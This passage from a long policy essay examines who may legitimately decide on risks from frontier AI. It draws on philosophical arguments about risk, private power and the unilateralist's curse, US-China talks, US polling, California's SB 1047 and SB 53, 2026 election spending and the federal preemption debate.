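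The agency would also need to hire people who understand frontier models, and developers can offer the same people valuable shares. A regulator with too few experts may approve whatever a company submits or delay everything. Officials may also have a reason to delay, because they may be blamed less for blocking a safe model than for approving a dangerous one.

Rules can protect large companies from competition. If a licence costs $50 million, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1% of its annual revenue on it, while a start-up with annual revenue of $100 million would spend half. The June draft avoided this by applying its main duties only to companies with revenue above $500 million. But a smaller company could train a dangerous model, so a threshold based on a model's capabilities would match the risk more closely. Fewer competitors might make the race safer, as in Jensen and colleagues' case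 of the very large subsidy, but the public would then depend on one or two very powerful companies.

Developers might also move abroad to escape a rule, and how easily they could do so depends on what it covers. A company that leaves Europe must still follow EU rules to sell its models there. A rule on training is easier to escape because a company can train a model in one country and sell it in another. Even then, the United States has some influence because it can restrict exports of the chips used for training. In November, President Trump said that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He was talking about keeping construction in the country, not about safety, but a government with that power could also make safety rules harder to escape.

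Chip restrictions do not stop developers in countries that can make their own chips. Countries may also keep their rules weak to attract developers or outcompete a rival. Companies can ask their governments for an agreement to prevent this race between states, but only governments can negotiate one.

### What the US-China talks could bind

The first official US-China talks on AI, in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that China naturally regards American proposals to limit a capability "as being a trap". But later that year, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear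 weapons.

Talks resumed in 2026, partly because Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed both governments. The presidents met three times that year:

| Meeting | What they agreed on AI |
|---|---|
| Beijing, May | To start a dialogue between the governments |
| Washington, September | To hold regular exchanges on risks and benefits, and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents |
| Shenzhen, November | That humans should be involved in major military decisions, and that the countries would develop "joint guardrails" |

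The military commitment is the most specific. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Each government controls its own armed forces, so it can carry out this promise without new laws for companies. But neither has announced a way to check whether the other keeps it. A human who approves a computer's recommendation in a few seconds might also count as "involved".

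Trump announced the guardrails without saying what they would contain, when the countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which gives China's account of the meeting, reports that Xi called for more coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. This shows some common ground, but it sets no specific limits on what developers can do.

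The incident channel could be useful sooner. If an American company's AI agent accidentally attacked a Chinese hospital, a quick explanation might keep China from treating the attack as deliberate. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on. California already requires such reports, but Congress has not made them a general federal requirement.

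None of these agreements slows AI development. A promise between presidents does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so each country would need domestic rules to enforce a limit on the pace of development. In the United States, a formal treaty also needs the support of two thirds of the senators voting. No international court could make either country comply by fining it. If one country cheated, the main penalty would be that the other also stopped complying or imposed trade restrictions.

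Each side would therefore need to see a violation early enough to respond. An incident channel reports accidents after they happen and reveals little about a rival's progress. Common Dreams suggests inspections based on chips and data centres, because only a few factories make the most advanced chips and frontier training needs very large sites. Inspectors could probably find such a site, but they could not tell from its chip count how fast its researchers were improving their methods.

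The politics were also difficult. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up. The United States tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China objected. For China, accepting a limit on AI while the United States restricts its access to chips could mean staying behind permanently. An agreement to slow down would probably have to cover chip restrictions as well as AI limits, but many American officials consider the restrictions essential to keeping their lead.

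## When is it wrong for private parties to decide?

Someone can make a good decision without having the right to make it. A surgeon who operates on a patient who has refused surgery does wrong even if the operation succeeds, while a parliament can have every right to pass a foolish law. Governments can be slow, badly informed or abusive, so a company or a donor will sometimes make a better decision than officials would, but that alone doesn't give the company or donor the right to decide.

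Legitimacy is the right to make a decision that binds or endangers others. A good outcome doesn't prove that a decision was legitimate, or even that it was sensible. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines an engineer who decides not to reinforce a bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing under a heavy transport. The bridge holds, but few people would say that this made her decision right. A developer that releases a dangerous model and has no accident may also have been lucky.

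Philosophers have given several reasons why some decisions belong to the public even when private parties might make them well. These reasons concern the risk a decision imposes, the power held by those who make it, and the likelihood of error when anyone can act alone.

### Risk without consent

Applied to AI, the argument from risk goes like this:

1. People have a right that others not expose them to a risk of harm, unless something overrides that right.
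2. Only a justification that the exposed person could accept overrides it. A larger benefit to somebody else is not enough.
3. A developer that trains or releases a model capable of catastrophe exposes people who have not agreed to the risk and have received no such justification.
4. The developer therefore has no right to go ahead on its own judgement alone.

The second premise conflicts with ordinary risk analysis, which adds up everyone's benefits and subtracts everyone's expected losses. Hansson gives the example of a gas leak in a chemical factory. If the manager sends in the only qualified repairman, the repairman has a 90% chance of dying. If the manager lets the gas out instead, each of 10,000 neighbours has a 0.1% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman goes in and 10 if the gas is let out, but Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to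 send the repairman, because it would be unfair to him. Many people would disagree and send him, but they would probably still think the manager should ask him first.

An obvious objection is that people impose risks on strangers all the time. Every driver slightly raises the chance that a pedestrian will die, and no driver asks the pedestrians. Hansson accepts this. If everyone had to agree to every risk, each person could block everyone else, which would produce "a society of stalemates". He therefore looks for a rule that allows driving but still protects each person, and arrives at it by correcting simpler ones:

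| When may someone expose a person to a risk? | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| When the total benefit to everyone is larger | It lets the majority profit by endangering a few |
| When she herself gains more than she risks | It forbids driving, because a stranger's journey does nothing for her |
| When she gains, or when several people run the same risk and the arrangement benefits her | It allows driving, but not a trade of different risks, such as living near different factories |
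| When the risk is part of a social system that works to her advantage | It allows a system in which one class does all the dangerous work and gains almost nothing |
| When that system is also fair to her | This is Hansson's own proposal, which he calls preliminary |

Driving passes the final test reasonably well, because most people impose similar risks on one another and benefit from the roads. Drivers also don't decide for themselves how much danger others must accept, because legislatures set speed limits and require licences. The comparison therefore supports letting private parties take risks within public rules, but that isn't enough to justify what many developers do now.

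An ordinary chatbot would probably pass too. A model with a real chance of causing a catastrophe is harder to justify. If a release has a one in 1,000 chance of killing a tenth of humanity, it raises each person's risk of death by one in 10,000. Hansson reports that the most common proposals for an acceptable risk of death are one in 100,000 and one in a million, and that proposals above one in 10,000 are hard to find. The people at risk would include many who never use AI, while the developer's owners would receive much of the gain.

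Catastrophes also differ from traffic deaths because they do not average out. If compulsory seat belts cut a region's expected traffic deaths from 400 a year to 300, the region can be fairly sure of saving about 100 people every year. Hansson points out that no number of other good decisions can offset a nuclear war.

A developer could answer that its model will help cure diseases, including those of people who will never pay for it. If true, this is the kind of justification the second premise requires. The argument does not by itself show that the public must approve every release, since a company might treat everyone fairly without asking them. To reach that conclusion, one must also assume that a company should not judge whether its own justification is good enough.

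Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, offers a way to assess this premise. He sorts people by whether a risk endangers them, whether they benefit from it and whether they decide about it, and then looks for troubling combinations. His method might give this result for the release of a frontier model:

| Group | In danger from a catastrophe? | Benefit from the release | Do they decide? |
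|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's leaders and main owners | Yes | Very large | Yes |
| Paying customers | Yes | Moderate | No, but they can stop paying |
| People who do not use AI | Yes | Uncertain | Only if their government acts |
| Future generations | Yes | Uncertain | No |

Unlike a factory owner who lives far from the smoke, the developer's leaders share the danger, so they have a strong personal reason to be careful. But they also have much more to gain than anyone else, and could sincerely accept a risk that most people in the other groups would refuse.

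### Power that answers to nobody

Even a developer that endangered no one could still have too much power over other people. The argument from power has two premises:

1. Free and equal people should not have to depend on the unchecked will of a private party for their rights and opportunities.
2. Some developers and donors can shape those rights and opportunities without answering to the people affected.
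3. These people therefore lack a freedom that others owe them, even if the developers and donors use their power well.

Cordelli (2020), in *The Privatized State*, objects that when governments hand over public work, such as running prisons or providing health care, to private organisations, people's rights depend on "the merely unilateral will of private actors" (quoted in Maffettone, 2024, *The Privatized State, Output Legitimacy, and Market Structure*). Her objection holds even when the service is good, just as a servant with a kind master is still not free. She proposes constitutional limits on outsourcing and more democratic control of public administration.

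Her argument fits some parts of the AI industry better than others. A company that sells a chatbot has not taken over any of the government's work. A private body that proposes an acceptable level of risk under Connecticut's certification pilot comes closer to doing so, although the state has to approve its proposal. The argument would clearly apply if a welfare office let a company's model determine who receives benefits.

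*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that private companies, like states, need to justify their power when they use automated systems to make decisions about people's careers, finances or health care, though not necessarily in the same way. The right method depends on the type of power and the burdens the method imposes, so a company that screens job applicants might need an appeals process rather than an election.

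Developers also write the principles their models follow when they answer millions of people. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, argues that a company does not gain the authority to set such principles by publishing them or thinking hard about them. Readers can see the principles but cannot change them. Abiri wants public institutions to decide instead. A company can invite the public to contribute, but *Power to the People?* (2022) warns that consultations run by private actors "cannot stand in for democratic politics". The company still chooses the questions and decides what to do with the answers.

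Maffettone thinks Cordelli gives too little weight to results. He writes that people who apply for benefits want someone to assess their case quickly and fairly, and care less about "the nature of the stamps" on the form. If applicants could choose among twenty firms to assess their claims, they might have more power than they have over a single government office. He also doubts that ordinary citizens would always supervise officials wisely, and says that few people in Naples, where he lives, think the bureaucracy's main problem is too little democratic control. Cordelli herself accepts that a badly malfunctioning state may have to delegate some of its work.

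Public officials may not meet Cordelli's standard either. *Bureaucratic discretion, legitimacy, and substantive justice* objects that they also make policy that citizens barely control. An agency that licensed frontier models would therefore have to answer to elected representatives and the courts in practice, not just be a public body.

Maffettone's point about competition applies to customers, who can leave a company that treats them badly, but not to someone whom a criminal might attack with the help of AI. She cannot protect herself by switching to another developer, and if there were twenty developers, any of them could endanger her.

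### Donors who choose public priorities

Donors raise a similar problem on a smaller scale. In *Just Giving* (2018), the political theorist Rob Reich treats large-scale philanthropy as an exercise of power. Rich donors choose which public purposes to support, often with a tax subsidy, and nobody can vote them out. If a donor saves 35 cents in tax on each dollar given, a $100 million gift costs other taxpayers $35 million, but the donor alone decides how the whole gift is spent.

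Reich still sees a role for foundations because they can pay for long and risky experiments that neither companies nor elected officials would support, and the public can later adopt or reject the results. In *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), Emma Saunders-Hastings argues that even a gift that does good can be objectionable if it puts the people it helps under the donor's control or overrides their judgement about their own lives.

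Most grants for AI safety research fit Reich's defence well. If a donor pays for a new way to detect deception by a model, other researchers can test it and developers can ignore it. A donor who paid half the salaries at a government testing office would have much more power, because the staff, however good, would know that the money might stop.

The size of a gift matters too. If AI companies' employees gave the $2.3 billion in the earlier example, they could decide what most outside safety researchers work on. A government could reduce this influence by paying for enough research of its own, without forbidding the gifts.

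### When any one company can go ahead

Good intentions would not solve another problem. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several parties who all want what is best for everyone and can each take the same action alone. They argue roughly as follows:

1. If any one party can act, the party with the most favourable opinion of the action decides for all of them.
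2. The party with the most favourable opinion has probably overestimated the benefit.
3. When an action would affect everyone, each party should therefore be less willing to act alone than its own judgement suggests.

Suppose five developers could each release a type of model that would do more harm than good. Each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking the release beneficial, and their errors are independent. The chance that all five get it right is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times, or 59%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41%. For N parties that each have a probability p of making this mistake, the chance is

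1 − (1 − p)^N.

Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. In one of their examples, many people could have released wild rabbits in Australia in the nineteenth century, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, to do it. He brought in a dozen or two in 1859 because he thought they would do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The curse also has a mirror image. If a plan needs everyone's agreement, the most pessimistic party decides, and too many good plans fail. If the five developers also have a 10% chance of wrongly thinking a beneficial release harmful, the chance of a mistake depends on how they decide:

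| Rule | Chance that a harmful release goes ahead | Chance that a beneficial release does not |
|---|---|---|
| Any one developer can go ahead | 41% | 0.001% |
| A majority decides | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

An agreement to slow down has the opposite problem, since one company that wrongly refuses to join can make it fail. The five developers would therefore find it too easy to release a dangerous model and too hard to agree on a common limit, even if none of them cared about profit. Commercial pressure makes both problems worse.

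The figures hold only if the developers' errors are independent. If all five developers rely on the same flawed test, they will be wrong together, and the chance of a mistake is 10% under every rule. Developers use many of the same methods and hire from the same group of researchers, so the benefit of a vote is probably smaller than the table suggests.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies. The parties can share their evidence and reasoning. If they can't communicate, each can demand a larger expected benefit before acting. In one version of their model, this margin is about half the typical error with two parties and equal to it with four. Finally, a party can keep its own opinion but let a law or a vote decide what it does, or in their words, "comply in action, defy in thought." American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to stop research that combined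 DNA from different organisms until they had discussed its safety together. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced guidelines for continuing the research.

Removing most of the bias in the table doesn't require democracy, since a vote among five chief executives would do it. But Bostrom and colleagues give two reasons why it might be wrong to let only capable parties vote. Such a vote excludes both the millions of people the decision would affect and those who could have acquired the capability but thought it too dangerous. A vote among frontier developers would leave out everyone who decided against building frontier AI, so it would start out biased towards going ahead.

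National laws don't fully prevent the unilateralist's curse either, because if each country sets its own rules, the rest of the world must live with the consequences of what the most permissive one allows.

The main objection is that people who acted alone have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with access to the documents presumably thought leaking them was wrong. Bostrom and colleagues admit that history might not support their principle, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum reply, emphasises this admission. Bostrom and colleagues answer the objection by suggesting that people may remember unilateral successes better than failures, and that a wider vote might have supported Ellsberg.

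A leaker like Ellsberg gives the public information it can use to judge a policy, whereas a developer that releases a dangerous model makes the public's decision for it, perhaps irreversibly.

### The case against democratising AI

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes having more people take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that AI does not create a need for legitimacy that wider participation would meet, and that new procedures would duplicate existing institutions. Participation takes time and money, which the people most in need of protection often lack. It also has moral blind spots, and Himmelreich thinks it is the wrong remedy for the injustices people complain about, such as biased hiring systems.

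Wielinga and Buijsman reply to several of these points in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (2024). They argue that existing laws don't make participation redundant, because laws leave many important choices open. A law requiring watermarks on AI-generated text, for example, would not settle whether employers may replace their translators with AI. Institutions can pay people to take part, and can ask them to decide how to govern a system, which takes less work than helping to design it. They also think that a process in which disadvantaged groups have real influence would probably reduce injustice. Even if it didn't, they argue, people should have a say in decisions that shape their lives.

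In a 2019 experiment, an algorithm divided goods among members of a group. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not make people think it was fairer, but letting them discuss and change the result did, even though 80% of the groups kept the original division. This suggests that people value control as well as a good result. But some participants may have thought the process was fairer because they tried the alternatives and found nothing better. People can also feel that a decision is fair when nobody had the right to make it.

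Himmelreich concludes that governments should make their executive and administrative bodies more democratic instead of inviting more people into every decision. He is therefore asking how to democratise AI, not whether to, and he does not defend rule by companies. A statute passed by an elected legislature and enforced by an accountable agency would avoid most of his objections. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) describe eight sceptical arguments as misconceptions but accept that democratisation may have real drawbacks.

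Some of the disagreement arises because "democratising AI" can mean different things. *Democratising AI* (Seger et al., 2023) distinguishes letting more people use AI, help develop it or share in its profits from giving them influence over how it is governed. A company that releases a dangerous model for anyone to download lets more people use it, but the company has made that decision for everyone on its own.

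### Should experts decide?

Most voters know little about how to test a frontier model, and developers employ many of the people who know most. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which is about AI systems in public spaces, proposes that residents decide what a system is for and how much risk is acceptable, and that experts choose the technical means within those limits. A legislature could similarly set a maximum risk for frontier models and leave the tests to specialists.

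The boundary is harder to keep in practice, because experts also have to decide how much evidence is enough. Hansson compares this to checking a revolver. Someone who has looked carefully may say he knows it is empty, but may still object if another person points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger. The evidence is the same, but a mistake could now kill him. Technical knowledge alone can't settle whether a developer must prove that its model is safe or a regulator must prove that it is dangerous, because that too depends on how bad a mistake would be and who would suffer from it.

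Hansson adds that the possibility of expert error can account for most of the risk. Suppose experts put the chance of a disaster at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that their method is wrong and the true figure is one in 1,000. The overall chance is then about 11 in a million, and more than 90% of it comes from the possibility that the experts are wrong. A citizen who worries more than the experts do may be taking that possibility into account.

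Sean Donahue argues in *AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy* that rule by experts, even experts who never made mistakes, would deny a people the chance to achieve something morally valuable together. This objection may matter less to someone who mainly wants to survive the next ten years, and it would be a weak reason to accept a much higher chance of catastrophe.

### People who have no vote

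No government represents everyone a frontier model could harm. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States, where several of the leading developers are based. If Congress approved a dangerous release, it would have no more permission from people in Kenya or Brazil than the developer has. So if it is wrong for a company to endanger people recklessly without their consent, it is also wrong for a democratic government to do so. A treaty would cover more people, though some of the governments that signed it would not be accountable to voters.

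Americans could still vote out a government that took too much risk, but they can't remove a chief executive who controls enough shareholder votes to keep his job. This partial accountability is better than none, especially if the law also protects foreigners, as a rule that makes a model harder to misuse usually does.

Future generations can't vote, and politicians who face an election within a few years have little reason to consider people who will be born in a century, so a foundation or a group of trustees might protect them better. But anyone can claim to speak for future people, who can't object. A developer could say it must race ahead because billions of them will benefit from AI, and a critic could say it must stop because billions might otherwise never be born. Concern for future people is a good reason to be careful with irreversible decisions, which would take away their chance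 to correct a mistake, but it doesn't show that any particular company or donor should decide for them.

### When the state does not act

If private parties had to wait for Congress to pass a general safety law for frontier AI, they might let a preventable disaster happen. Even Cordelli, a strong critic of private power, sets out responsibilities for private actors where governments have already handed over much of their work.

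What private parties may do in the meantime depends partly on whether others can undo it. The microbiologists of 1974 stopped their own work, said why, and agreed to restart only under common rules, which left the question open for others to settle. A donor can pay for research while a government builds an institution to take it over, and a company can admit outside evaluators before a law requires it.

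A developer can misuse this argument by saying that somebody will build dangerous AI anyway, that its rivals are careless, and that it therefore has a duty to build it first. But building it would expose people to one risk to protect them from another, without asking which they prefer. The developer's claim would be more convincing if an independent body had compared the companies' safety, and if the developer would stop once its rivals did.

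### Does restraint need permission?

These arguments suggest a possible rule: a private party needs a mandate to impose a grave risk on others or to set terms they cannot escape, but not to restrain itself. Four decisions show how well this rule works.

A developer that pauses training of its next model endangers nobody and takes away nothing that people already have. The pause may be a mistake, for instance if a less careful rival takes the lead, but the developer is entitled to make it. Withdrawing a model already in use is different. If a hospital has come to depend on it, the developer owes the hospital notice and time to find a replacement.

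The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is a borderline case. A company that refuses to sell a model for autonomous weapons is limiting its own conduct, but if it sold the model and had secretly designed it to refuse orders that the contract allowed, it would be setting terms for an elected government.

A donor usually needs no public mandate to fund open research, because others can ignore the results. This changes if the research creates a danger, such as a method for making much more capable models, or if public officials come to depend on the donor.

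When AI companies agree to slow development, each restrains only itself, but together they can leave customers with no alternative supplier. If they also punish companies that refuse to join, they are governing the industry and therefore need public authority, which an antitrust exemption with public supervision could provide.

But it would be strange to require companies to have a mandate for slowing down and not for racing. They also set terms for everyone when they race, and the risk they impose may be much graver. By this standard, both are wrong unless a public authority has approved the terms. If no authority acts, an open and temporary agreement to be careful seems easier to justify than a race, though the agreement may still be illegal.

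Nearly every product puts someone at risk, so requiring a mandate for every release would lead to Hansson's society of stalemates. A small chatbot update should not need a mandate, but a model that could help someone make a biological weapon should, because the people it endangers cannot avoid the risk and could not undo the harm. A model can also do harm during internal tests, as in the attack on Hugging Face, so a mandate might have to cover training and testing too.

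The line therefore depends on how grave a risk must be before a company needs permission. A legislature could set that threshold in advance and let companies decide below it. If companies set it themselves, the unilateralist's curse applies again, because the company with the loosest threshold determines how much risk everyone else faces.

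## Do democratic levers work in practice?

A legislature may have the right to limit what frontier developers do and still fail to act, even when most voters want it to. Voters' opinions affect a developer through legislation only if candidates respond to them, legislators pass a law, no governor or president vetoes it, and officials enforce it. Americans have been trying to get AI rules through these steps since 2024.

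### What voters want

The results of three 2026 polls lean in the same direction. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) and Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) both report surveys of randomly recruited panels. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports an online Reuters/Ipsos poll.

| Poll | Question | Answers |
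|---|---|---|
| Pew, February, 5,119 adults | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Too quickly 63%, right pace 19%, too slowly 2% |
| Annenberg, June and July, 1,320 adults | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | Too little 68%, right amount 22%, too much 8% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September, 1,277 adults | Would slowing down AI development be good or bad? | Good 55%, bad 13% |

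In the Annenberg survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little. When the Reuters/Ipsos poll asked people which of two goals mattered more, 73% chose safe and responsible development and 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world.

However, most people doubt that the government would regulate AI well. 67% told Pew they had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, while only 5% had a great deal or quite a bit. For companies, the figures were 59% and 8%.

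It is harder to say how much voters care about AI. In an NBC exit poll in November 2026, 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their choice, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. But *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reported just before the election that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues deciding their votes. Both can be true, because voters can consider many issues major and still rank most of them below the cost of living.

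The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of electricity prices. A vote against a data centre is therefore weak evidence that the voter wants safety tests. Opposition to a new data centre nearby rose from 49% to 61% between Annenberg's two surveys in 2026. The share wanting more regulation rose only from 65% to 68%, which could be chance.

Politicians respond to the people who will vote on an issue, and those people may have very different views from the majority. Suppose a district has 300,000 voters, divided as in the Annenberg survey. If 1% of those who want more regulation vote on that issue alone, they cast 2,040 votes. If 10% of the much smaller group who think there is already too much regulation do the same, they cast 2,400, so a candidate gains more votes by siding with the smaller group.

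### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI safety law, shows what can happen to a popular demand on its way to becoming law. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 calculations to train. It would have required developers to take precautions against mass casualties and other severe harms, allowed penalties before any harm occurred, and created a state agency to oversee developers.

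In a public letter that July, Anthropic asked the state to penalise companies for harm they caused rather than for inadequate precautions beforehand, and it opposed the new agency. Wiener accepted many of its requests. He removed the agency and most penalties that could apply before harm occurred, though the attorney general could still ask a court to stop a dangerous release. He also replaced the requirement for "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with a lower standard, "reasonable care". Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

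OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it, and OpenAI argued that Congress should set the rules. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign. Both houses passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that a model's size and cost were a poor guide to its danger, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

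Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. In June 2025 they recommended more disclosure, incident reports, outside assessments and whistleblower protection. Wiener based SB 53 largely on their recommendations, and Newsom signed it a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write, publish and follow one | Large developers must publish and follow one |
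| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | None |
| Dangerous release | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |

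The requirements that survived mostly make developers disclose information, while those that could have stopped a release disappeared. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030. Legislators removed that requirement in September 2025, even though the governor's experts had recommended outside assessments. The maximum fine also fell. For a first violation that caused harm, SB 1047 allowed a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $10 million for a $100 million training run. SB 53 limits fines to $1 million.

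Under SB 53, the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own safety plan. But the developer writes the plan and can weaken it later, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law took effect in January 2026, and in February Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, reports that legislators in other states also replaced broad bills with more targeted ones after vetoes. Some of what California dropped became law elsewhere, including compulsory yearly audits, which Illinois adopted in 2026.

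### What the campaign money bought

AI companies and investors tried to influence the 2026 elections through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on campaigns as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light national regulation. Its main donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stricter oversight and gets much of its money from Anthropic.

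Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports how much the groups raised, based on federal election filings. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports their spending and results shortly after the vote.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million, half from Anthropic |
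| Spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future was less successful than its win rate suggests. Many of its candidates held safe seats, and most of those in competitive races lost. Meta separately planned to spend $65 million on state elections, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

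The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, the legislator behind New York's frontier AI law, who ran in a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost in June. One race isn't enough to tell whether the money decided the result, particularly when the losing side spent more. But a state legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores might hesitate to write a similar law.

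The victory also hurt Leading the Future. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. The super PACs then avoided most of the close general-election races. HR NEWS cites The Intercept's analysis of election filings, which found that the two networks put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

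Campaign spending did not reliably win politicians' agreement either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and supported state AI rules that the group's donors opposed. Both groups mostly campaigned on issues other than AI or backed candidates who would probably have won anyway, so the results are weak evidence of what voters thought of the groups' AI policies.

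### What the November results changed

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Wiener won a House seat, as did Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI safety caucus.

A determined minority can still block a law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so even if every Democrat agreed, they would need four Republicans. McQue (2026) points out in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats* that President Trump could then veto the bill. If every member voted, the Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans to override him. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligence, told McQue that Trump might be persuadable because "he changes his mind every day".

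States may act sooner. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of government in six more states. They also won the attorney general's office in five states, including Texas and Ohio, and this could lead to more enforcement of existing laws.

### The fight over preemption

Whether state victories last depends on whether federal law preempts, or overrides, them. Technology companies want one national standard because different definitions and duties in each state are expensive to follow, especially for small firms. Their opponents fear that Congress will remove the state rules and put little in their place.

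Congress has so far refused to preempt state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, legislators also left preemption out of the annual defence bill (Broadband Breakfast's *Lawmakers Unveil Defense Bill Without Spectrum Veto Language, AI Moratorium* (2025)).

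Trump then tried to discourage state laws without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to challenge them in court and denied some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development at all, the Los Angeles Times reported in *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). By June, it was offering to support federal laws on children's online safety and digital imitations of people in return, according to Stan's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (2026).

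An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but White House pressure can still work. In February 2026, the administration wrote to the leader of the Utah Senate that a frontier safety bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican, was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without opposition, but it died in the Senate. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Utah voters seem not to have minded Fiefia's bill, since he beat a sitting state senator in the June primary with 69.5% of the vote (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)).

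As of December 2026, no federal statute overrides the frontier safety laws of California, New York or Illinois. The main proposal, the FRONTIER Act, was introduced in July. That version would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, the subjects of most state frontier laws. Developers would instead report serious incidents to a new Commerce Department official, according to Capitol Releases.

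The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected that preemption would start at once, while the federal system of private audits would take years to build. Illinois's audits begin in January 2028, so Congress could cancel them before the federal replacement was ready.

On 19 November one of the two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed "floor preemption" instead. A federal floor replaces only weaker state rules, while a ceiling also replaces stricter ones. If the federal law required an audit every two years, Illinois could keep its yearly audit requirement under a floor but not under a ceiling. At the end of November, the full text of Trahan's version was not yet public, and her Republican co-sponsor had not agreed to it.

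Fiefia told a panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states should keep control of matters such as fraud and children's safety (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Public opinion is compatible with that division. When Annenberg asked in the spring who should lead on regulating AI, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states and a third were unsure. But support for federal leadership does not necessarily mean support for canceling state laws before Congress has passed its own.

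### Asking citizens directly

Outside elections, some governments and companies have asked ordinary people for their views on AI. In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose participants by lot so that the group resembles the population, give them time to hear from experts, and ask for recommendations.

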